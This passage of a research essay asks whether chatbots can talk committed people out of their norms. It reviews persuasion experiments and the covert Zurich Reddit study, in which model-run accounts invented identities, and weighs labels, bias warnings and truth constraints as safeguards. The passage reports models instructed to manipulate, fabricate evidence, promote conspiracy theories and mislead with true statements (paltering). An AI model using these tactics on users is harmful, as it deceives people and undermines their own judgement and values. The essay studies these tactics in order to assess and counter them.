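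A chatbot could use the same methods on the vegetarian without mentioning animals. It could ask her to imagine the host's disappointment, get her to agree that kindness matters, and suggest that she take a small piece when the plate comes round. It could equally well help her plan how to refuse.

Akbulut and colleagues also measured both beliefs and actions, and found further mismatches between them. When they told Gemini to use manipulative tactics in conversations about food supplements, more people switched to the supplement it favoured than in the control group. But people who had talked with Gemini were no more likely than the control group to give up part of their bonus for a trial of their chosen supplement. Participants in India strengthened their existing beliefs less than those in the UK and US did in the conversations about policies and supplements, yet they were more willing to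 act. This difference could have many causes, including how people in each country use rating scales.

### Persuading and mobilising

Political campaigners distinguish persuading people from mobilising them. Persuading changes which side someone favours, while mobilising gets someone to act on a view they already hold. For example, a campaigner might persuade a Conservative voter to switch to Labour, or mobilise a lifelong Labour supporter to go out and vote, which may not change her opinions at all.

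The petition experiments seem to have changed opinions and behaviour in different people. When Hackenburg and colleagues separated participants who already supported the petition from everyone else, they found that opinions had changed mainly among the non-supporters and behaviour mainly among the supporters.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 people talk with a model about mother pigs, and 50 of them already support the petition. Without the conversations, 20 supporters and 2 of the others would have signed. Afterward, 35 supporters and 4 of the others sign. The conversations have added 17 signatures, 15 of them from people who already supported the petition. The other 50 people may now think better of the petition, but 46 of them still haven't signed it.

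For the vegetarian, this finding matters more than the overall rise in signatures, but it is also less secure. It was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't registered it as a prediction in advance. Supporters also had less room to raise their ratings, although a check suggested that this didn't explain the difference. The researchers counted people as supporters only if their agreement was above 5 on a seven-point scale, so the "non-supporters" included people who were mildly in favour. The result is therefore weaker evidence about people who objected to the petition than it seems.

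Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and getting people to act are distinct processes, but a single process could also produce this pattern. For example, people might sign once their enthusiasm reaches 6 out of 7. A conversation that moves a supporter from 5.9 to 6.1 would then get a signature while hardly changing her opinion, whereas one that moves a sceptic from 3 to 4 would change his opinion much more, but he still wouldn't sign. This would also explain the result on facts, if facts mostly move people who are far from signing. In that case, changing someone's mind does eventually change what they do, but one conversation is rarely enough.

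### What the vegetarian already wants

If models mostly get people to do what they already favour, the vegetarian seems fairly safe. It would be easiest to get her to ring the host and mention her diet, which she may have been putting off out of embarrassment. Getting her to eat the lamb would be more like getting a signature from someone who disagrees with the petition, and the experiments give little reason to think models are good at that. On this interpretation, models might do more to help people keep their norms than to get people to break them.

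But the vegetarian also wants to be a good guest, and she may want to eat the lamb because it smells delicious. A chatbot that can't change her mind about killing animals might still get her to act on these other wishes, just as it gets someone who already agrees with a petition to sign it.

People who break their diets do seem to have had such wishes beforehand. In Rosenfeld and Tomiyama's survey, some people ate meat to make a social situation go smoothly, five had been craving it, and four wanted to taste it. One 38-year-old man wrote that at big family gatherings he would feel guilty for not appreciating the effort his mother and grandmother had put into the meal. Faunalytics' *Eating Meat To Fit In*, a summary of the survey, reports that just over half reacted negatively to having eaten meat, most often with guilt. Many of them evidently still thought they should have kept to their diets.

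*Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) found a similar effect with chatbots, although in a healthier direction. Immediately after talking with either of two chatbots, people who were ambivalent about their diet became more willing to change what they ate, especially if the chatbot was designed for counselling. Their knowledge and their views on the risks of a poor diet and the benefits of a better one hardly changed. The study measured intentions, not what people ate, and willingness may have risen after both chatbots partly because participants were asked twice. Still, the chatbots seem to have strengthened a wish people already had without giving them new beliefs to support it.

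A committed person surely does have a wish that the commitment holds back, since nobody needs a resolution to avoid things they have no wish to do. But the petition experiments don't show that a model can release such a wish. The petition's supporters were probably held back by inertia. They hadn't heard of the petition, or had never got round to looking for one, and a friendly conversation followed by a form solved that problem. The vegetarian has an objection to eating meat, and she will still have it when the plate arrives. To get her to eat the lamb, the chatbot would have to weaken the objection, supply an exception to it, or distract her from it.

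How much she wants to eat the lamb may therefore matter as much as how firmly she holds her norm. Rosenfeld and Tomiyama cite research showing that vegetarians stick to their diets more strictly if meat disgusts them or if being vegetarian is central to their identity. If a woman finds lamb revolting, a chatbot can't appeal to her appetite, only to her wish to be polite. Another vegetarian might be just as sure that eating meat is wrong but miss it every day, and both women could get the same score on a questionnaire about moral conviction.

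### Claude against professional fundraisers

Giving away money is closer to a sacrifice than signing a petition. The final experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best performers. They instructed the model to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

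The experiment included 2,888 members of the public. Each had a text conversation, typically about ten minutes long, with a canvasser, Claude, or a model that discussed something unrelated. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

| Conversation partner | Extra donation compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Professional canvasser | 6.6p |
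| Claude | 21.3p |

Claude persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, by 6 percentage points, and the people it persuaded gave about 13p more. People also rated Claude higher for empathy and for the strength of its arguments.

The canvassers had to persuade people by typing, which they weren't used to. In a chat window, they couldn't benefit from having a face and a voice or from being awkward to walk away from. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude would be more persuasive than canvassers in person, but it is still relevant because people ask chatbots for advice in text.

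Part of a model's advantage in text comes from how quickly it writes. Another of the paper's experiments compared how well models and elite debaters, including world champions, changed people's opinions on policies. The models sent an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters sent 54 words after about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the models write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, the models' lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. The slower models also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Groups that made more claims changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were accurate.

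The researchers didn't test whether this applies to donations, with Claude raising more money because it typed faster. The petition experiments give a reason to doubt it, since packing a conversation with facts about the issue helped change opinions but didn't help get signatures. Claude's facts, however, were about what a donation would do. A slower Claude might have raised just as much, or it might have raised no more than the canvassers.

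Claude's effect on donations also seems to have been temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave people from the donation experiment another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked with Claude or with a canvasser didn't give detectably more to Save the Children than the control group did. In the experiments on policies, the models' effect on opinions fell from 12.9 percentage points to a still detectable 1.9 after five to ten months.

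### When a machine asks for something wrong

Every action in these experiments took little money or effort and was respectable. Hardly anyone has a moral rule against giving 20p to Save the Children or signing a petition about trees, and most people would think slightly better of someone who did either. Hackenburg and colleagues name dieting among the higher-stakes behaviours that future research should examine. But giving up a diet still isn't breaking an ethical norm, because a person can do it without thinking they have done anything wrong.

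No published experiment has tested whether people can be talked into acts they have already called wrong. The closest evidence comes from studies of advice to cheat for money and from experiments in which machines give people orders.

In four experiments with about 1,700 online workers, researchers tested whether people would obey an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor. In the first experiment, participants played a human resources officer who had to recommend a pay cut for Jamie, a single parent with a two-year-old. After they chose a figure, their supervisor told them to cut Jamie's pay by $4,151, saying that single parents take more days off. Some participants believed the supervisor was a person, and others believed it was a computer program called CompNet. A separate group of people rated the instruction as clearly wrong.

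Participants moved 31% of the way from their own figure towards the supervisor's when the supervisor was human, and 24% of the way when it was CompNet. In the last experiment, participants believed they were setting a bonus for a real partner who, like them, was a single parent. The supervisor told them to recommend only 8 cents, saying that single parents are tired and distracted. They moved 40% of the way towards that figure when the supervisor was human and 29% when it was an AI.

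People obeyed the AI less, but they didn't ignore it. Recording people's own figures first gives some idea of what they thought was fair before anyone told them otherwise, but it doesn't show that they acted against their norms. They may have found the supervisor's reasoning convincing, or moved their figure a little because they had been asked to reconsider it. There was no comparison group that chose twice without an instruction. In the last experiment, participants could also earn money by setting a bonus that matched their partner's actual performance on a task, so some may have treated the instruction as a useful forecast instead of an unfair order.

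In *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found that people follow an AI supervisor less than a human one even when it recommends doing the right thing. This suggests that objecting to a machine's unethical instructions doesn't fully explain why people obeyed the AI less. Xu, Zhao and Yu attribute their result to people worrying less about how an AI will judge them. If so, this lower concern helps protect people from an AI supervisor's unethical instructions, but also makes them less likely to follow its good advice.

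Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, found no such reluctance. They adapted Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter ordered people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Twenty people took orders from a professor and 20 from a humanoid robot. The shocks were again fake, and the researchers stopped at the tenth button, which supposedly delivered 150 volts. In each group, 18 of the 20 pressed all ten buttons. According to Science in Poland, the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth button, while the two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth.

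Most people presumably think it's wrong to give a stranger painful shocks for making mistakes, so this is closer to norm-breaking than anything in the petition experiments. But with 20 people in each group, the true rates of obedience could easily differ by 15 points or more. Nearly everyone in both groups obeyed, which also left little room to detect a difference. A difference did appear when people had a boring job to do. In an experiment described by SWPS University, where the researchers work, people changed the extensions of an average of 355 computer files under a human supervisor and 224 under a robot.

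Participants may also have been deferring to the university scientists who set up the study rather than to the robot, and they could reasonably have assumed that those scientists wouldn't let anyone get hurt. The vegetarian hasn't agreed to obey any institution behind the chatbot on her phone. The robot also followed a script and never argued that shocking people was acceptable, so we can learn little about persuasion from people's obedience to it.

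Many of the people whom Köbis and colleagues hired to report die rolls refused to cheat when a person told them to. They never met that person, so refusing wasn't awkward. The vegetarian can also refuse the chatbot's advice without awkwardness, but refusing the lamb is awkward because she cares what the host thinks of her. The chatbot can remind her of that just before she leaves for dinner.

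## What an average effect says about one committed person

Suppose researchers ran the dinner experiment with a large group of vegetarians, and 10% ate the lamb after a neutral chat while 30% ate it after a persuasive one. The average effect would be 20 percentage points, about the same as the larger effect on signatures that Hackenburg and colleagues found. That average doesn't imply that the persuasive chatbot would make a particular vegetarian 20 points more likely to eat the lamb.

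An average rise of 20 points could mean that everyone's chance of eating the lamb rose from 10% to 30%. It could also mean that the chance rose from 10% to 57% for 40% of the group and from 10% to only 12% for everyone else (0.4 × 47 + 0.6 × 2 = 20). The first case is alarming, but the second is fairly reassuring if the most committed vegetarians are in the group that hardly moved. Some people might even have become less likely to eat the lamb, like the settlers who were angered by an offer of money. The average would still be 20 points if 30% of the group became 8 points less likely to eat it and the rest became 32 points more likely.

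The researchers would see 10% and 30% in all three cases. They can't tell which case is true by watching one person, because she either talks to the persuasive chatbot before this dinner or doesn't. They have to compare committed people with less committed ones, which takes far more participants than measuring the average effect.

### Sixteen times as many people

Statisticians call a difference between the effects in two groups an interaction. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Andrew Gelman (2023) considers an experiment on N people, half of whom get the treatment. To estimate the average effect, researchers subtract the untreated half's average outcome from the treated half's. The standard error of this estimate, the typical size of its error due to chance, is 2σ/√N, where σ is the spread of individual outcomes.

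To find out whether the treatment has less effect on committed people, researchers have to estimate its effect separately for committed people and for the rest, then subtract one from the other. This divides the sample into four groups, because each estimate compares treated with untreated people. If half the participants are committed, each group has N/4 people. The result combines four averages, each noisier because its group is smaller, so the standard error doubles to 4σ/√N.

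Interactions also tend to be smaller than average effects. Gelman assumes an interaction half the size. For example, if a treatment adds 15 points in one group and 25 in the other, the 10-point difference is half the average effect of 20. With half the effect and twice the error, the ratio of effect to error is a quarter as large. Because error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, restoring that ratio takes 4², or 16, times as many people. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and if it did, the estimate would on average be more than three times too large.

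Subgroup results can be unreliable even in a study of 2,566 people. In the eight-week chatbot study, Velez and colleagues found that covert arguments moved people who trusted the chatbot nearly three times as far as people who didn't (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

The factor of 16 depends on Gelman's assumption about the size of the interaction. If the effect is 40 points in one group and zero in the other, the interaction is twice the average effect, and researchers can detect both with the same sample size. So a study large enough to detect the average effect could also show that committed people were immune to a chatbot, provided it included enough of them. Researchers would need a much larger sample to show that committed people were only somewhat more resistant than others, which seems more likely.

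### Vegetarians who eat meat

Researchers also need to know who is committed, and people's descriptions of themselves aren't enough to show it. *A US‐Based Epidemiological Analysis Reveals Large Discordance* (Storz, Huber and Koeder, 2026) examined a survey of 15,489 Americans from 2007 to 2010. About 2.2% considered themselves vegetarian, but half of them reported eating meat or fish when interviewers asked what they had eaten on two particular days. In *The Netherlands Cohort Study*, half of the self-described vegetarians also reported eating meat, though very little of it.

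If a chatbot made the less strict half of a group like this 40 percentage points more likely to eat the lamb and had no effect on the strict half, the average effect would be 20 percentage points.

Conduct alone doesn't show that someone is committed either. In the American survey, 4% of people reported eating no meat or fish on either day, but only 1.1% also called themselves vegetarian. The others may just have gone two days without meat. Researchers should therefore require both a stated commitment and a record of keeping it, as Storz and colleagues recommend for studies of diet.

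Few people in a general sample would pass both tests. Velez and colleagues recruited 3,160 Americans, and a sample of that size would include about 35 such people. If half of them talked with a persuasive chatbot and half with a neutral one, the margin of error on the effect would be around 30 points either way. Recruiting committed people directly makes more sense, because the study's average effect is then the effect on them. The factor of 16 matters only if researchers also want to compare them with everyone else.

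A perfect record may be too strict a test of commitment. In *A Comprehensive Examination of Vegan Lifestyle in Italy*, only 48.6% of vegans reported no deliberate exceptions in the past year. People made 18% of the exceptions to avoid disappointing others and about 10% to avoid embarrassment. A person may have a perfect record because they never had to disappoint a host, and someone who gave in once may have refused 20 other times. The best evidence of commitment is that a person has kept the norm when doing so was hard.

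### Helpful participants and paid attention

Participants sometimes guess what researchers hope to find and behave accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Guessing this is easy in a persuasion experiment. People who had one open conversation about basic income rated how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them 1.55 standard deviations higher than people who had chatted about autumn.

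Demand effects are usually small. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five kinds of political experiment with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling people the purpose of the study didn't change the results. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, hinted at the answers they wanted in 11 standard tasks and estimated that demand could shift responses by 0.13 standard deviations on average. A review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

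But small effects aren't always negligible. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues about the hypothesis. These cues moved responses an average of 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, more than half the effect of the open conversation about basic income. The predicted range for individual effects runs from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. Committed people seem especially likely to move away from it. A vegetarian who realises that researchers are testing her resolve may want to show them how firm it is, in which case the study would underestimate how much a chatbot could sway her at an ordinary dinner.

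Measuring what people do instead of asking them about it removes part of the problem, since people also describe their own behaviour as better than it was. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, 28% of participants said they had voted when official records showed they hadn't.

Experiments also guarantee that participants hear the persuader's argument. Velez and colleagues calculated that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, one open conversation during a paid survey would shift the vote by 21 percentage points, and eight weeks of covert arguments would shift it by about 1 point. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and added features to encourage talk about the economy, but 40% of those assigned to the covert arguments never encountered one. When the chatbot did mention basic income,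 it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The larger figure is the better guide for a vegetarian who asks a chatbot what to do about the dinner, because she will listen without being paid to. An experiment that assigns everyone a conversation can't show how many committed people would ask for one, so researchers should find out beforehand which participants would want advice.

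### A study that would answer the question

Honesty is a better norm to study than vegetarianism, because a small lie can take a few pounds from a research budget without harming anyone else. Researchers can also tell who lied if the die rolls appear on a screen, as in the experiments on delegation.

A month before the main session, participants would rate the wrongness of 30 everyday acts, including reporting a false number to earn more money. They would also say whether the false report would still be wrong if only a research budget lost money. Someone who already makes an exception for research budgets wouldn't break her norm by lying in the study.

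On another day, participants would report ten rolls for money, knowing that the researchers would pay whatever they reported. The stakes would need to be several pounds, because a test with low stakes would exclude hardly anyone. In the delegation experiments, where lying earned at most 25 cents, 95% of the people who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The researchers would keep only those who called the lie wrong without exception and reported every roll truthfully. Some of them would lie the second time anyway, through regression to the mean, but random assignment would spread them evenly across the groups.

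In the main session, each person would have a ten-minute text conversation and then report another ten rolls. The researchers would randomly assign participants to one of three partners:

1. A model that argues for inflating the numbers, with instructions not to deceive anyone.
2. A model that discusses the same choice without taking a side.
3. A person with the same goal and instructions as the first model, and a bonus for succeeding.

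Comparing the two models would show what the arguments add beyond reopening the question. Including the human persuader would show whether a model is more dangerous than a persuasive friend. The experiment with professional fundraisers shows that this second comparison is practical. Human persuaders waited online while its software assigned people to a human or a model as they arrived.

Participants would also rate the lie again, which would help to distinguish a lapse from a change of mind:

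| | Still thinks the lie is wrong | No longer thinks so |
|---|---|---|
| Lied | Lapse | Gave up the norm or found an exception |
| Told the truth | Kept the norm | Changed their mind without acting on it |

Asking people about lying for money in general, as well as about this lie, would separate those who gave up the norm from those who found an exception. People who answer after lying may be defending what they did, but if they answer beforehand, the reminder may make them more honest. The researchers could therefore ask a random half of each group before the rolls and the other half afterwards.

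Six weeks later, everyone would rate the acts again and report ten more rolls without talking to anyone first. A person who had lapsed might be honest again, but one who had given up the norm would probably lie again.

### How many people it would take

The advice to cheat from GPT-J raised the share of people claiming an unearned six by roughly 14 points in an unselected group. Suppose a current model has a somewhat smaller effect on committed people, so that 10% lie after the neutral conversation and 20% after the persuasive one. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, it has to be 2.8 times its standard error, which gives:

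n per group = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of people who lie in the two groups being compared. If p₁ is 0.1 and p₂ is 0.2, *n* is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196 people per group. If 81% of participants finish, as in the eight-week study, the researchers would need to start with about 242 people in each group, or 726 across all three groups.

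A sample of 726 is modest by the standards of recent persuasion research. But finding that many vegetarians who met both tests in the American survey would mean screening about 66,000 people, unless the researchers recruited through vegetarian groups.

Other comparisons would take more people. If the human persuader got 15% to lie, showing that the model was more effective would require about 900 people in each of those two groups. If the model raised lying from 20% to 40% among less committed people, distinguishing that 20-point effect from the 10-point effect on committed people would require a total of about 2,040 people across four groups.

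Finding no effect would be informative but wouldn't rule one out. If 10% lied in both groups of 196, the true effect could still be as large as 6 percentage points. Any effect the study did find would be an average across committed people, some of whom might be much easier to persuade than others. That average would still be a far better guide to how the vegetarian would respond than one that includes people who don't mind lying or eating meat.

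### The Zurich experiment

The proposed study would ask for consent, which would make some participants wary. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich avoided this problem by not asking for consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used accounts run by language models to argue with people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users who change their minds, even partly, award the other person a "delta".

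*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, reports that model replies written from the post alone earned deltas 17% of the time. The rate was 18% when the model also had personal details that another model had guessed from the user's history, and 9% when it wrote in a style learned from successful comments. Human comments earned deltas 3% of the time.

The researchers argued that earlier experiments had relied on paid participants who knew someone was watching them. That is a fair complaint, but their own evidence has serious weaknesses. They replied to 1,061 posts and dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. They also compared the models with whatever comments people happened to write, instead of randomly assigning posts to a model or a person. A delta doesn't show how firmly someone had held a view, or whether they did anything differently afterwards.

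The models also invented personal histories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators released. By its classification, 43% of the comments claimed a social, professional or personal identity and 65% appealed to first-hand experience.

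The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but said disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible" and that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They also said they had checked every comment for harm, and that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views. The moderators replied that nobody had agreed to let researchers manipulate them. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Others worried that users would stop trusting the forum.

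Responsibility for the study is disputed. The researchers say in their summary that the university's ethics committee approved it. According to the university's account in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. The university says the lead researcher left before the experiment began. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal. It later told 404 Media (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*) that the results wouldn't be published. The researchers eventually issued a full apology.

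In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may do without consent only if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method is available, and the knowledge is worth it. They must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission too, and thinks the study probably didn't count as low-risk because it involved an invented trauma therapist.

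The claim that no other method was available now looks weak. Velez and colleagues also tested covert persuasion in everyday use, but their participants had agreed to take part in a study and knew they might encounter persuasive information. The researchers acknowledge that this knowledge may have reduced the effect. That is a real drawback, but researchers can estimate and report it.

### Testing someone's integrity

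Consent doesn't settle whether the proposed study would be ethical. If the study found the 10-point effect, the persuasive model would have led about 20 of the 196 people in its group to tell a lie that they had called wrong a month earlier and would not otherwise have told. The human persuader might lead ten more to do the same. Before agreeing to take part, participants should therefore know that someone may try to talk them into acting against their values. This warning might make the results less representative, because people who are sure of themselves might be more willing to sign up, but hiding the risk would be worse.

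Debriefing can undo some of the harm. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the researchers told participants afterwards whether their persuader had been a person or a model, and gave them the correct answers to the quiz questions. Researchers studying honesty could do the same and offer a second conversation presenting the opposing arguments, but a participant who had lied for a few pounds would still know that she had done so.

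For vegetarians, this sort of harm could be worse. One vegetarian quoted in *An Important Part of Who I am* reported feeling "very guilty and disgusted" after eating meat. In *The Treatment Experiences of Vegetarians and Vegans with an Eating Disorder*, patients who had to compromise on their diets said this made recovery harder. Pressure from treatment is very different from hearing an argument, but researchers would still need to exclude anyone with a history of eating disorders. Serving real meat to the rest seems hard to justify when a study of honesty could answer much of the same question.

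A small lie about dice is also easier to put right. At the debriefing, the researchers could let everyone privately return any money they felt they shouldn't have taken. Returning money would be some evidence that a person who lied still held the norm.

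## Disclosure, factual limits, refusals and law

Researchers can debrief participants and let them return money they shouldn't have taken. But a vegetarian who asks a chatbot about dinner gets no debriefing, so any protection has to work before she eats. Companies and governments have proposed labels, warnings, rules limiting chatbots to true statements, refusals and legal bans. Most of these would help only if the chatbot deceived her or did something recognisably harmful, which it didn't do in its reply about the lamb.

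### Telling people that a machine is talking

A label saying that advice comes from an AI stops people from mistaking it for a person's. If people trust machines less on moral questions, the label should also make them defer less to the advice. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI, and Leib and colleagues used their die-roll experiment to test whether people cheat less when they know the advice comes from an AI.

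Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not measurably reduce its effect. People who read GPT-J's advice to cheat reported an average die roll of 4.59 when they knew only that the author was equally likely to be a person or an AI, and 4.61 when the researchers told them it was an AI. People who received no advice reported an average of 3.98. Allowing for chance, the label could have removed at most about two fifths of the advice's effect.

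The unlabelled group already knew there was an even chance they were hearing from a machine, so a label might have a larger effect on someone who firmly believes they are hearing from a person. That wouldn't apply to the vegetarian, who opened the chatbot herself and knows it is a machine.

If advice to cheat works as an excuse, there is little reason to expect that labelling the adviser as an AI would help, because people seem to share blame with an AI about as readily as with a person. When participants rated how responsible the adviser was for their report, the average was 28 out of 100 among those who knew it was an AI and 27 among those who knew it was a person.

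*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for opinions. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an "expert" AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The rise was about 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label (with a margin of error of about 2 points either way), and almost the same as with no label. However, calling the AI an expert may have offset some distrust.

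Other experiments have found that labels do have an effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. In another, people thought an AI source less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. A label may therefore affect what people think of a message more than how much the message persuades them. The participants who rated a philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but followed both about equally, fit this pattern.

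### Warning people about bias

People who know they are talking to a chatbot don't necessarily know what it has been instructed to do. In the Hong Kong study, Teng and colleagues let participants know they were talking to a machine but hid its instructions to change their ratings. A warning about bias should help more than a label identifying the chatbot as a machine, because the warning gives people a reason to discount what they read.

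Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and all in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided. Even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect.

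In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they started writing and told others straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift in opinion.

Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in mind. A warning about the assistant doesn't clearly prevent any of these, because by the end the essay is the participant's own. Similarly, people in the park experiment defended reversed opinions that they took to be theirs.

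The same thing could happen if the vegetarian asks a chatbot to draft her message to the host. She might know that the chatbot tends to smooth things over, and still feel committed to eating the lamb after sending a cheerful note that doesn't mention that she is vegetarian.

Warnings may work better when people hear an open argument against a norm they have kept for years, since people with strong convictions resist opponents they can see. But voters in the candidate experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and their views still shifted. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings may need to appear alongside each biased suggestion, but nobody in the Williams-Ceci study received warnings that way.

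### Limiting a model to true statements

Models persuade partly by supplying large numbers of factual claims. If much of their persuasive effect comes from false claims, requiring them to say only accurate things should make them less able to mislead.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Their paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, is a retitled version of the conspiracy paper discussed earlier. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for or against the theory.

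The table gives the average change in belief and, when the model argued for the theory, the share of its supporting claims that a fact-checking system rated false.

| Model | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
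| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every row except the third. With that permission, GPT-4o raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and its ordinary safeguards made little difference. The consent form had said that information in the study might be inaccurate, so a general warning did not prevent the effect here either. In the first experiment, people rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it, and it raised their trust in AI more.

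Arguing for the truth did have one advantage, because it produced large shifts in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it more than 60% less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but only slightly less effective at arguing against them. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't do so, and it often argued against the theory as it set out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the others, the model kept 64% of the effect it had without the restriction. By a rough calculation from these figures, slightly more than half of the total reduction came from weaker arguments, and the rest came from the conversations where the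 model didn't argue for the theory.

The researchers hadn't registered this third experiment in advance, but it was the same as the second except for the new instruction, and the difference in results was large. This is good evidence that a factual limit can work.

Corrections worked too. In the first experiment, belief fell 19 points after a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment went from 49% confidence in a chemtrails theory to 99% after the conversation, then to 10% after the correction.

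Some of this drop may not last, because people gave their new ratings right after confirming that they understood they had probably read false claims. Still, they were told what was wrong with particular claims, whereas users of the writing assistants got a general statement about bias, which had no effect. A correction would have to reach the vegetarian before they ate.

In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it had much less effect on posting, even when they changed beliefs just as much. Claude produced the largest rise, about 9 points, which could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about spreading something that may be false, partly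 because it could damage their reputation. At the dinner, however, concern for reputation favours eating the lamb, because refusing it would be embarrassing.

### When every sentence is true

The factual limit worked on conspiracy theories largely because they are false. The fact-checking system rated 91% of them false, so a model that searched for accurate evidence kept finding evidence against the theory it was supposed to promote. A model arguing for the lamb would not have this problem, because it can make its case with accurate evidence.

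A fact-checker would probably pass every statement in the chatbot's original reply, and someone could build a longer case for eating the lamb from equally accurate statements. The reply leaves out that the vegetarian foresaw evenings like this one and resolved to refuse anyway. This omission doesn't make the reply false, but it may matter more to her decision than anything the reply includes.

Costello and colleagues found that paltering, or misleading people with true statements, can also work for conspiracy theories. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for the theory still raised belief by 11 or 12 points in the first two experiments and by 5 in the one with the factual limit. Claude persuaded people at least as much as Gemini did with less than half the share of false claims, though the models differed in many other ways.

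Paltering is also harder to identify in ethics. If accurate facts lead someone to believe that the moon landing was a hoax, we know that those facts were misleading. But people will disagree about whether someone who comes to believe that it is acceptable for a guest to eat lamb has been misled.

A factual limit can still help protect norms. It would rule out lying about meat stock in a soup, or talking a donor out of his pledge with invented evidence that mosquito nets go unused. It would also have removed some of GPT-J's stranger advice about dice, but left most of the egoistic advice about the laptop.

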